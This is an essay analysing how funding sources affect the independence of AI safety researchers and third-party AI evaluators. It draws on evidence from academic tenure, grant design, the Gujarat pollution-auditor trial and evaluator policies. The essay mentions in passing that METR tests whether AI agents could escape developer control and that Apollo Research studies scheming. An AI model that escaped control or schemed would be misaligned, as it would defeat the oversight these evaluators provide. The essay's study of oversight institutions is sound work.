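Adam Smith studied at Oxford for six years in the 1740s. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that most of the university's professors had long ago "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". They were paid whether they lectured or not. Smith reasoned that people like an easy life, so a man whose pay doesn't depend on his work will do as little as his superiors allow. At Oxford, a professor's superiors were the other members of his college, who would overlook one another's idleness.

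Smith also disliked letting a superior, such as a bishop or minister, dismiss teachers. The threat of dismissal would make a teacher give his lectures, but the superior would understand little of the work and might judge it on a whim, so the teacher would protect himself by flattery instead of by teaching well. Smith preferred the fee that each student paid to the teacher, which Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* treats as a teacher's natural income. A teacher with a hundred paying students can annoy any one of them without risking much of his income.

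People who worry about dependence in AI safety propose much the same remedies: income that nobody can easily withdraw, and income from many payers. Smith objected that secure income protects lazy people as well as brave ones. Economists have since tested his objection by studying professors.

### What professors do after tenure

A professor with tenure has a permanent post that a university can end only for a serious reason. American universities usually grant tenure after about six years on probation. Besides protecting free speech, tenure is supposed to encourage ambitious research. Someone who tries a bold idea and fails can look much like someone who did nothing, so an employer who wants bold ideas may have to promise not to punish failure.

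In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) checked whether professors behave this way. They collected by hand the career histories of everyone who worked in a top-50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014. They followed 980 of them from five years before tenure to ten years after, counting their papers in 51 leading journals. They called a paper a "homerun" if it was among the 10% most cited of its year and a "bomb" if it was among the 10% least cited.

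| Papers per person | First two years after tenure | Following eight years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | down 30% | down 15% |
| Homeruns | down 30% | down 35% |
| Bombs | – | up 35% |

The first drop after tenure means little, because universities grant tenure just after people have done well, and candidates hurry to finish papers in time. The later decline is harder to explain away. Age alone doesn't explain it, because output peaked around the tenure year whether people got tenure in their fifth, sixth or seventh year. Committee work can't explain all of it either, because busy professors would presumably drop their weakest projects first, yet the weakest papers were the only kind that became more common.

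Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure, but their figures don't quite fit this. Cautious researchers should produce fewer failures as well as fewer successes, and these economists produced more failures. They may have stopped trying so hard, as Smith would have predicted, but their citation records would look the same if they had started trying stranger ideas, most of which didn't work.

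Tripodi, Wang, Jones and colleagues studied more than 12,000 American researchers in 15 disciplines and measured novelty separately (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They also found that publication rates peak just before tenure and that professors write fewer highly cited papers afterwards, but the later papers were more novel. At least some of the lost citations therefore seem to result from trying new things, though the average could still hide many professors who were working less hard.

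Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that publication rates dropped suddenly after tenure in fields such as mathematics and business, but mostly held steady in biology and medicine. This may be because tenured biologists still have to win grants to pay their laboratory staff. Tenure secures the professor's own salary, which frees a mathematician almost completely from depending on funders but a biologist only in part. It would also only partly free an AI safety researcher who needs a cluster of expensive chips.

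Neither study looked at whether tenured professors are more willing to contradict a funder or a powerful colleague, which matters more here than citations. A professor could publish half as much and still be worth protecting if the remaining papers included one that nobody else dared to write.

### Long grants to people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich American charity, gives biologists funding that is less secure than tenure but more secure than an ordinary grant. It chooses people and lets them work on what they like. At the time of the main study, it reviewed them after five years, was fairly forgiving at the first review, and gave those it dropped about two years to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funded defined projects for three to five years and was much less patient with failure.

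Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the second group so that its record before the appointments resembled the first group's, then compared how each group's output changed. The Howard Hughes scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and nearly twice as many among the most cited 1%. They also published more papers that hardly anyone cited, and moved further from their earlier topics. Bolder research should produce more papers at both extremes of citation, a pattern the economists' record did not show.

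The blog Nintil suggests that an effect this large may be too good to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself was unsure whether the model would work beyond a small elite. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks people it expects to excel, and its judges may have seen promise that publication records don't show. Its grants were also larger and more prestigious than the NIH's, so their length may explain only part of the benefit.

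*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) uses a survey experiment to separate the effect of a grant's length from other factors. Professors at 150 American universities were each offered a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work. With longer grants, only tenured professors said they would be more willing to take risks. Tenured and untenured professors both said they would be less concerned with speed, but neither group became more interested in checking that results were accurate. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger changed the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

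The professors didn't seem to value longer grants very much. On average they would give up about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, and they valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms have more effect on who applies than on what the winners do.

### A researcher on a one-year grant

On this evidence, funding a young safety researcher for two years instead of one may do little to make their work bolder. Like an untenured professor with a longer grant, a researcher who hopes to join a lab still has to impress a hiring committee soon. But the professors in the survey had salaries, and their hypothetical grants paid for research, while a safety researcher's grant often covers living expenses. That gives the safety researcher more reason to value the extra time, and the survey can't show how they would respond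 to it.

Longer grants also give the funder fewer chances to punish a researcher. Over ten years, a researcher on one-year grants faces nine renewals, and a researcher on five-year grants faces one. If an offended funder has a 5% chance of refusing each renewal, the first researcher has a 37% chance of losing the income and the second has a 5% chance. If a researcher criticises the funder in the first year of a five-year grant, the funder may also be less angry by the time the grant is up for renewal.

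Long grants give researchers secure income but make a funder's mistakes more expensive. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $150,000 a year and 30 turn out badly. If it reviews them after one year, it can stop the bad ones. If it has promised five years of funding, it will spend another $18 million on them, out of a total of $75 million. That is a large loss when nobody is sure which research is useful, and a funder with little staff time may find it hard to distinguish the 30 bad grants from those that are merely unfashionable.

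A funder could adapt Howard Hughes's winding-down period into a cheaper arrangement by promising three years of pay and deciding each year whether to add another. A researcher it decided to drop would still have two years' pay, which is enough time to finish something and look for another funder. The funder would keep its annual review, but researchers would find the threat of losing their pay much less frightening with two years' notice than with a few months'.

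### Endowments, savings and outside jobs

An organisation with an endowment can live on its investments, so it doesn't have to ask anyone for money. Smith thought this made universities complacent. He said the richest and best endowed were the slowest to improve what they taught, while the poorer ones had to pay more attention to "the current opinions of the world" because their teachers' income depended on their reputations. Smith meant this as praise for the poorer universities, but a critic of AI safety might see it as a weakness, since researchers who must follow current opinion can't easily oppose it.

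The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, in 2021. Two years later it organised an open letter calling on every lab to stop training more powerful AI systems for at least six months. Few grantees of a cautious foundation would have done that. But the institute's leaders had been warning about AI since 2014, so the donation probably gave them more resources and freedom to promote a view they already held.

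A safe endowment is expensive. An organisation that spends 4% of its capital each year needs $125 million to support a $5 million budget. The founders of Anthropic have pledged enough to create several hundred such endowments, but the owners of an endowment that kept its Anthropic shares would still be hoping for Anthropic's success. To make an organisation independent of the company, the donor would have to give the money irrevocably and let the organisation sell the shares.

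Savings do the same for one person on a smaller scale. A researcher who earns $100,000 and spends $60,000 can save enough in three years to live without pay for two. Salaries at frontier labs are several times higher, so the people best able to afford independence are those who have already worked for a lab, as Richard Ngo did at OpenAI. This gives the field some well-informed critics with time to write, but most of its financially independent thinkers will have a similar background and may still own shares in the labs they worked for.

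A researcher without savings can still earn a living from an outside job. A lawyer who commented on an article in Transformer advised researchers to avoid relying on one source of income, for instance by combining paid work outside AI with small grants from any willing funder, but admitted that this takes more time and effort. This arrangement suits someone who writes essays about strategy much better than someone who runs experiments on large models. Almost every important contribution to AI safety so far has come from people who were paid to do the work.

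### The Future of Humanity Institute

An organisation with enough money can still be closed by the institution that hosts it. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and for years it was the best-known academic centre for research on human extinction and the long-term effects of AI. It had donors, including Open Philanthropy, which awarded it more than £13 million in 2018. But it belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

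The institute's researchers blamed a bureaucracy that couldn't cope with a fast-moving group. Anders Sandberg, who wrote its final report, also admitted that they had put too little effort into getting on with the faculty. Some observers have pointed to the scandal over a racist email Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, but the email became public in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began. Oxford has said little about its reasons. It may have had good ones, since a university legally employs everyone on its payroll, whoever supplies the money.

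The institute depended on its host for the right to employ people, its offices and the Oxford name. Donors couldn't replace these, so more donors would not have saved it. Suppose an institute has a 90% chance each year of keeping its only funder and, independently, a 90% chance of keeping its host. If it needs both, its chance of surviving the year is 81%. A second funder, equally reliable and able to cover all the costs alone, raises that to 89%. Adding more funders can't raise it above 90%, because the institute still needs its host.

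Anyone planning an independent organisation therefore has to consider everything the organisation can't do without. For an AI safety group, that could be a university's permission, the charity that handles its payroll, or access to a lab's models. Some former staff continued their work elsewhere. Bostrom, for example, set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which needed new money almost at once.

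### One payer in Soviet genetics

If a field has only one funder, the whole field can adopt that funder's mistakes. Soviet genetics is an extreme example. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Joseph Stalin favored, rejected the theory that organisms inherit traits through genes and promised quick improvements in crops. In August 1948 he told the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then dismissed geneticists, laboratories closed and publishers withdrew textbooks. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most famous plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964.

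He had the police as well as the budget, so the case is as much about tyranny as about funding. Coefficient can't arrest anybody, and a researcher it turns down can look for a job elsewhere or publish online. Still, some Soviet geneticists survived under another patron. Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, took several of them into his own institute in the late 1950s, officially to study the effects of radiation. He could defy Lysenko because the state needed physicists. Even in a dictatorship, then, a second patron with his own budget and different priorities could keep alive a discredited theory that turned out to be right.

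### Five funders and one opinion

Having several funders helps an unusual project most when they decide separately. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of supporting the project. If five funders decide separately, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the project has a 41% chance of starting. If all five always make the same decision, the chance is 10%, the same as with one funder. If they copy one another half of the time and decide separately the other half, it is about 25%.

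The number of funders therefore matters less than how they decide. Five foundations that hire from the same few organisations and ask the same three experts for references may behave like one or two, although a researcher will still have to write five applications.

Even with truly separate funders, most of the unusual projects that start would depend on just one. In the example, a project has a 33% chance of attracting exactly one funder and an 8% chance of attracting two or more, so four out of five projects that start would lose their funding if their only funder left. More funders widen the range of what a field studies, but they don't make the individual researcher much safer. For that, the researcher still needs a long grant or some savings.

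By the same arithmetic, having many funders also helps bad projects. If nine in ten grantmakers would reject an experiment as dangerous, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of five would accept it. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can each act alone, the more likely it is that the most mistaken of them will act. Jan Kulveit's group kept quiet about ideas that might have made AI more capable, but with enough donors, somebody would have paid another group to publish them. A field could handle this by letting any funder start ordinary research while asking for wider agreement on the few projects that might do lasting harm.

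### How the S-process divides a donor's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a method for getting several opinions out of one donor. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". The donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, appoints a group of recommenders, who read the applications and give their own judgements. A round works roughly like this:

1. Each recommender says how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, at what total a further dollar would do no good, and how fast the value falls in between.
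2. The recommenders read one another's notes, discuss the applications and change their figures if they wish.
3. The donor reads the notes or watches recordings of the discussions. He then describes the recommenders in the same way, by stating how much he values giving each of them a first dollar to direct, and how fast that value falls.
4. A program hands out the money in small steps, say $1,000 at a time. Each step goes to the recommender whom the donor currently values most, and from there to whichever applicant that recommender currently values most.
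5. The donor looks at the result and can adjust it.

In an invented funding round, for example, a donor has $60,000 and trusts Ann, Bob and Carol equally. Ann and Bob both give project X a value of 10 for the first dollar, falling steadily to zero at $100,000, and project Y a value of 5, falling to zero at $50,000. They think project Z is worthless. Carol gives Z a value of 8, falling to zero at $80,000, and sees no use in X or Y.

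Each recommender directs $20,000. Ann and Bob give all of theirs to X, because even after X has received $40,000, they value its next dollar at 6, more than the first dollar to Y. Carol gives hers to Z. If the donor had followed the average of the three sets of figures, X would have received $55,000, Y $5,000 and Z nothing. A majority vote would also have given Z nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's system deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That round had twelve recommenders, six in the main track and three each in the freedom and fairness tracks. Between them they directed about $17.3 million. The program also created a thirteenth, artificial recommender by averaging the others and gave it $1.69 million.

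The three tracks mostly funded different organisations. Of the 80 organisations in the announcement, 54 got money from only one track, and three got money from all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from the main track and $54,000 from the freedom track. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 although two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. The disagreement is a little smaller than these numbers suggest, because the tracks had different purposes and a recommender may skip a good project if somebody else is already paying for it.

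Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the groups that Oliver Habryka said Open Philanthropy would no longer fund, received $513,500 from a second funder. Having another funder clearly made a difference to such organisations.

But all the money in the S-process was still Tallinn's. He chose the recommenders, decided how much weight each would have, and could change the outcome or make other grants on his own. Several of the recommenders who agreed to publish their names, including Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, are well-known writers in the same circle as many applicants. The S-process involves more people in judging applications, but the field still depends on one funder for this money. If Tallinn lost his fortune or his interest, all twelve recommenders would lose their influence over these grants at once.

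The fund is also small compared with what the field now spends. Its gifts rose from $2 million in 2019 to a peak of $41 million in 2024 (from a copy of its home page preserved by Longterm Wiki). Up to $12 million of its 2026 round is for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. A larger donor could use the same method. Coefficient, for example, could let some of its staff spend part of the budget without a colleague's approval.

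### Regranting

Regranting is a simpler way of doing this. A donor gives an individual a budget, and that person chooses which projects to fund. FTX's Future Fund gave budgets to about a hundred people in 2022. Manifund, a nonprofit platform, has since given smaller budgets to a changing group of AI safety researchers and publishes their decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly lets selected people send money to applicants before a funding round has finished, through "speculation grants" that totaled almost $5 million in 2024.

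A regrantor can act in days and may know of people no foundation has heard of. But regrantors mostly know people in their own social circles, so a hundred regrantors from one circle will have many acquaintances in common. When FTX collapsed, all its regrantors lost their budgets at the same time, however different their tastes had been.

Small donors sometimes use their own money to support work that large funders have turned down. In early 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp, a low-cost online programme in which newcomers work on projects part-time, warned that it might have to close because large funders had rejected it. One of its two organisers believes that nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and accepted only projects that aimed to stop its development. A former participant who had gone on to Apollo Research called the lack of funding "insane" and gave €5,000. Four of the six people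 on this donor's team had attended a camp.

Another commenter put the chance that funders had refused for good reasons above 30%. That estimate is fair, and a grateful alumnus is a poor judge of whether a programme is worth running. But the alumnus had no obligation to the grantmaker and knew things about the programme that a grantmaker with many applications to review probably didn't.

### Lotteries among the good proposals

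Some funders use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. One reason to do this is that reviewers are much worse at ranking good proposals than most applicants suppose. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (2011), Nicholas Graves and colleagues took the scores that Australian panel members had given to 2,705 proposals and simulated what slightly different panels would have decided. Only 9% of the proposals were funded every time, and 61% were rejected every time. The other 29% were funded in some simulations and rejected in others, so for them the existing system was already a slow and expensive lottery.

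New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for some of its exploratory grants since 2013. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues found that 63% of the applicants who answered their survey approved of this and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among applicants who had won funding, and it fell to 40% for other kinds of grant. The British Academy began a trial of lotteries for small grants in the humanities and social sciences in 2022, and later reported that its awards were reaching a wider range of researchers and universities. These trials show that a lottery is workable and that most applicants will tolerate one, but they did not test whether it makes researchers more outspoken.

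Choosing grant winners partly by lottery might protect researchers who criticize a grantmaker. Suppose a grantmaker ranks 100 applicants and funds the top 20. A researcher who would have ranked 15th publishes a criticism of the grantmaker, drops to 30th and gets nothing. If the grantmaker instead draws 20 winners at random from the top 40, the researcher has a 50% chance with or without the criticism. An annoyed grantmaker could still push the critic below 40th place, but that would mean calling a decent proposal bad, which is harder to justify to a colleague than calling it the 30th best.

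With a lottery, however, a researcher who could have counted on a grant now has only a chance of getting one. This makes lotteries a poor way to decide renewals. It is hard to keep a team together if chance may end its funding every two years, and people who fear for their jobs leave for an AI lab. A lottery makes more sense for first grants, where the applicant has less to lose and the funder knows least about the applicant.

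Apart from fairness, lotteries are useful because they create two groups of people who differ only by chance. If Coefficient drew lots among its borderline applicants and asked winners and losers the same questions a year or two later, it would learn whether its grants change what people are willing to say about it.

### Governments as a second source

Governments look like the natural second funder, since they don't own shares in a frontier lab and are outside the field's social circles. Several have started to fund AI safety. According to a commenter on the same Transformer article, a £15 million round from the UK's AI Security Institute could pay for only half the projects the institute wanted to support.

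The money was not entirely separate from the labs. The round was part of the institute's Alignment Project, whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI joined later. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, now leads Resolution, which Coefficient funds. None of this suggests that the partners interfered, but a researcher who wanted a funder with no link to the labs would have to look elsewhere.

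In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for research on making learning systems safe. Open Philanthropy, already a funder in the field, provided $5 million of this, but the NSF's academic reviewers chose the winners. This gave researchers whom Open Philanthropy had rejected a second chance. Having independent reviewers distribute an existing donor's money can help a field more than adding a new donor who consults the usual reviewers.

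Some alignment researchers would rather have no money than government money. They argue that politicians don't understand the problem and so will ask the most respected experts for advice. If a large budget attracts thousands of mediocre researchers, the respected experts will soon be mediocre too, and will reward work like their own. Good research would still happen, but newcomers would have trouble finding it. Medicine can survive this because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no such test for the dangers that matter most.

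One critic found this too gloomy, replying that private grantmakers also rarely study the technical details and rely on superficial signs of quality. The critic pointed to France, which gives unusually many mathematicians permanent public posts and has won almost as many Fields Medals as the United States, despite having a fifth of the population. That comparison supports secure jobs more than it supports government funding, and mathematicians, unlike AI safety researchers, can check one another's proofs to judge success. But the gloomy argument is about spending a lot of money quickly in a field where people can't recognise success, so it applies just as well to private donors in 2026.

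Governments can also put pressure on the researchers they fund, as happened in 2025 when American scientists removed words from their grant proposals. This is less of a worry for a field that already depends on private donors, such as AI safety, than for sexual health or climate research. A government minister and a Facebook co-founder are unlikely to object to the same things, so a researcher who can apply to either has more freedom than one who must please both.

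### New donors from Anthropic

Far more money may come from Anthropic's staff and founders. Thousands of people are about to become rich enough to give large sums, and they have worked on AI and disagree with one another about many things. As individuals, they can also fund work that a foundation can't easily support. American law bars private foundations from supporting political campaigns and restricts how they fund lobbying, but individuals may give to both. Coefficient has asked for more independent funders for such reasons. It estimates that the opportunities it passes to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar of its own AI safety spending.

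Whether the new donors add independent judgement depends largely on whom they ask for advice. By one grantmaker's estimate, only about 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and three of them were on Coefficient's technical safety team in late 2025. Busy engineers with $5 million to give away will be tempted to let one of these people decide. If each independent decision-maker has a 10% chance of backing an unusual project, and a thousand donors follow three independent advisers, the project has a 27% chance of being funded. If fifty of those donors decide for themselves, the chance is over 99%.

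That second figure holds for a project that is unusual in some neutral way, such as an odd branch of mathematics, but not for a campaign to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful models. Most of the donors chose to work at Anthropic, and many still do. If each of the fifty has only a 0.5% chance of paying for such a campaign, it has a 22% chance of finding a backer, about half its chance with five ordinary funders. Critics of the company expect the money to go overwhelmingly to technical research for this reason, and some also expect people who want to halt AI development to lose their place in the field.

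They may be too pessimistic about the individuals. Holden Karnofsky would pause AI if he could, and some employees will leave and change their minds about the company. Much of the money might also not reach charities for years. Many American donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. The law sets no deadline for making grants, and in a typical year more than a third of these accounts make none.

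Outsiders will be able to judge what the new donors add by who gets their grants. If most grants go to organisations that Coefficient already supports, the field will have more money but the same opinions, and the grantees will have a second funder with a stronger interest in one company. If a good share goes to competent groups that the established funders turned down, the donors will have added some judgement of their own. The earliest evidence will probably come in 2027, when most of the employees can first sell their shares. It would help if the donors published their grants as promptly as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

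## Separating payment from judgement in evaluation

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A factory could often buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

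Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the rest they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it. A reputation for leniency no longer won an auditor any business.
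- They paid auditors from a common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

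At the end of the second year the engineering colleges also took repeat readings at factories under the old rules, which allowed a comparison.

| Rules | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to repeat readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Auditors under the old rules had also favoured numbers just below the limit, which would not attract attention. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Under the new rules, the figures were 39% and 14%, so some auditors were probably still making numbers up.

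Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes hardest. The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on the reports, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

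### Why the trial cannot say which change worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately and thought some would fail alone. Paying auditors from a common pool does little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor. A higher fee also does little if nobody checks the readings, since the auditor can still invent them and keep the money.

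There is suggestive evidence about two of the changes. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling from one season to the next, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses mattered, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old rules also reported more accurately when someone had recently repeated their readings, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

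The trial rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest people. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories that it had not chosen and that did not pay it. The laboratory experiments on auditors' bias lacked this field evidence. The result is also encouraging for any profession whose members all know one another, because it means that new rules can improve the work of the people already doing it.

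Under Gujarat's old audit system, auditors filed false reports despite several safeguards, because each factory chose its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most fifteen factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

AI evaluation could copy some parts of the new system more easily than others. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, much as the engineering colleges repeated a chimney reading. A judgement that a lab's safeguards are good enough is harder to repeat, because two competent, careful teams may disagree. Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas AI has perhaps a dozen well-known evaluators,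 many of whom specialise in different risks.

### An institute with two payers

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has long kept funding separate from judgement. Since 1980 it has studied how air pollution affects health, with about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. The companies would save money if exhaust turned out to be harmless, while the agency wants evidence that will survive a challenge in court.

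Neither payer chooses the researchers. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which had no part in selecting them, reviews the finished studies and publishes its comments alongside them. The institute publishes all the results, including findings of no effect.

Its best-known test came in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on these studies when it set stricter limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the data, but the researchers had promised to keep participants' records confidential. The institute recruited a team under the statistician Daniel Krewski to reanalyse the data independently. In 2000 the team confirmed the main findings and also found that the link was stronger among people with less education. Vehicle makers had helped to pay for this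 work, which strengthened the case for reducing air pollution.

One institute's success is weak evidence for a general rule, since it may have had unusually good leaders. But its split funding does make it less dangerous to offend a funder. A result that annoys the companies will probably please the agency, so the institute is unlikely to lose both halves of its budget over the same study. An evaluator funded by five AI safety donors who share a worldview would not have this protection.

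Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier labs pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs set up, would provide the initial money. The fund would resemble Gujarat's common pool, but the pool was only one of the changes made there. If each lab could pick its evaluator, or the labs together could pick all of them, evaluators would still gain by pleasing the labs.

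### METR and Apollo Research

METR, which tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, relies mostly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Refusing employees' gifts is becoming expensive, because METR cannot take the donations that Anthropic's staff have pledged.

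METR makes one exception, for tokens. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text, and several let METR use a significant number for free. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator shouldn't have to pay a company to test its model. Free tokens for other work are closer to a donation, since METR would otherwise have to buy them.

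METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest among its staff where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its policy includes a test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is the right question, but METR's own staff have to guess how the outsider would answer it.

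By contrast, Apollo Research, which studies scheming, generally charges companies a market price for its work. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it also refuses grants and investments from companies it expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

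Charging fees makes Apollo less dependent on donors, but a fee can influence an evaluator even when it doesn't depend on the findings. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million per assessment, and the lab is 90% likely to hire it again after a reassuring report but only 60% likely after a damning one. The damning report then costs the evaluator an average of $300,000 in future fees, even though both reports earned the same fee. METR has no fee to lose, but the same reasoning applies to the access it could lose.

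### What the evaluators ask for

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September, set out what would make such evaluations credible. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. The document's signatories range from Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such predictions.

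They set minimum conditions for an evaluator to be "meaningfully independent". Frontier labs should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. It should have full editorial control and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.

This definition allows a lab to pay an evaluator, as Apollo prefers. It also allows the evaluator to hire people from the lab and rely on donations from the lab's investors, if it deals with any conflict of interest openly. The standard is low, though the signatories call it a minimum, and a stricter one might have excluded most organisations able to do the work.

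Their other conditions address ways a lab can hurt an evaluator without changing its fee. They want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also want labs to embed several evaluators and let them disagree publicly. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and could speak directly to the company's board. They could also publish their findings after a time-limited process in which the company may remove only material such as trade secrets and private data.

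### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Bak-Coleman replied in November that the forum's members fail the test of independence themselves. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the evaluators. He expected defenders to answer that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees had sold theirs. He thought this missed the point, because the public cannot inspect each person's motives and so has to judge the whole arrangement.

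The oil comparison is better at showing how the arrangement looks than how it works. An oil investor who secretly wanted a weak watchdog would have a simple motive, but Jaan Tallinn's motives are mixed. Tallinn, whose fund has recommended grants to METR, has invested in Anthropic but also wants limits on AI companies. Evaluators who depend on people like him have some reason to be gentle with Anthropic and some reason to raise alarm about AI. Bak-Coleman's diagram of who funds whom cannot show which reason is stronger.

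People involved in the forum answered by pointing him to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) reviewed the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and found several gaps.

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company being evaluated or its direct competitors, so somebody who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered no to the question. Another METR researcher contributed to a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving the company, and the checklist did not mention that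 either.

The first example is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman took it from METR's own report. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. That gap in the checklist would matter more with an evaluator that disclosed only what the checklist required.

Another gap is that AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could go ahead with the evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

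The forum could close both gaps with a few sentences. It would be harder to stop hiring from the labs, since people who have worked in one know where to look for problems and which reassurances to distrust. A four-year ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who understand current training methods. Bak-Coleman mentions a compromise from American cardiology. Experts with a tie to an affected company, including a competitor, can discuss a medical guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain how the company works and leave the conclusions about OpenAI to others.

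None of his examples shows an evaluator changing a finding to please anybody, and he doesn't claim they do. Such a change would be very difficult to detect from outside. The Gujarat researchers could catch auditors only because somebody else had measured the same chimneys.

### Access without payment

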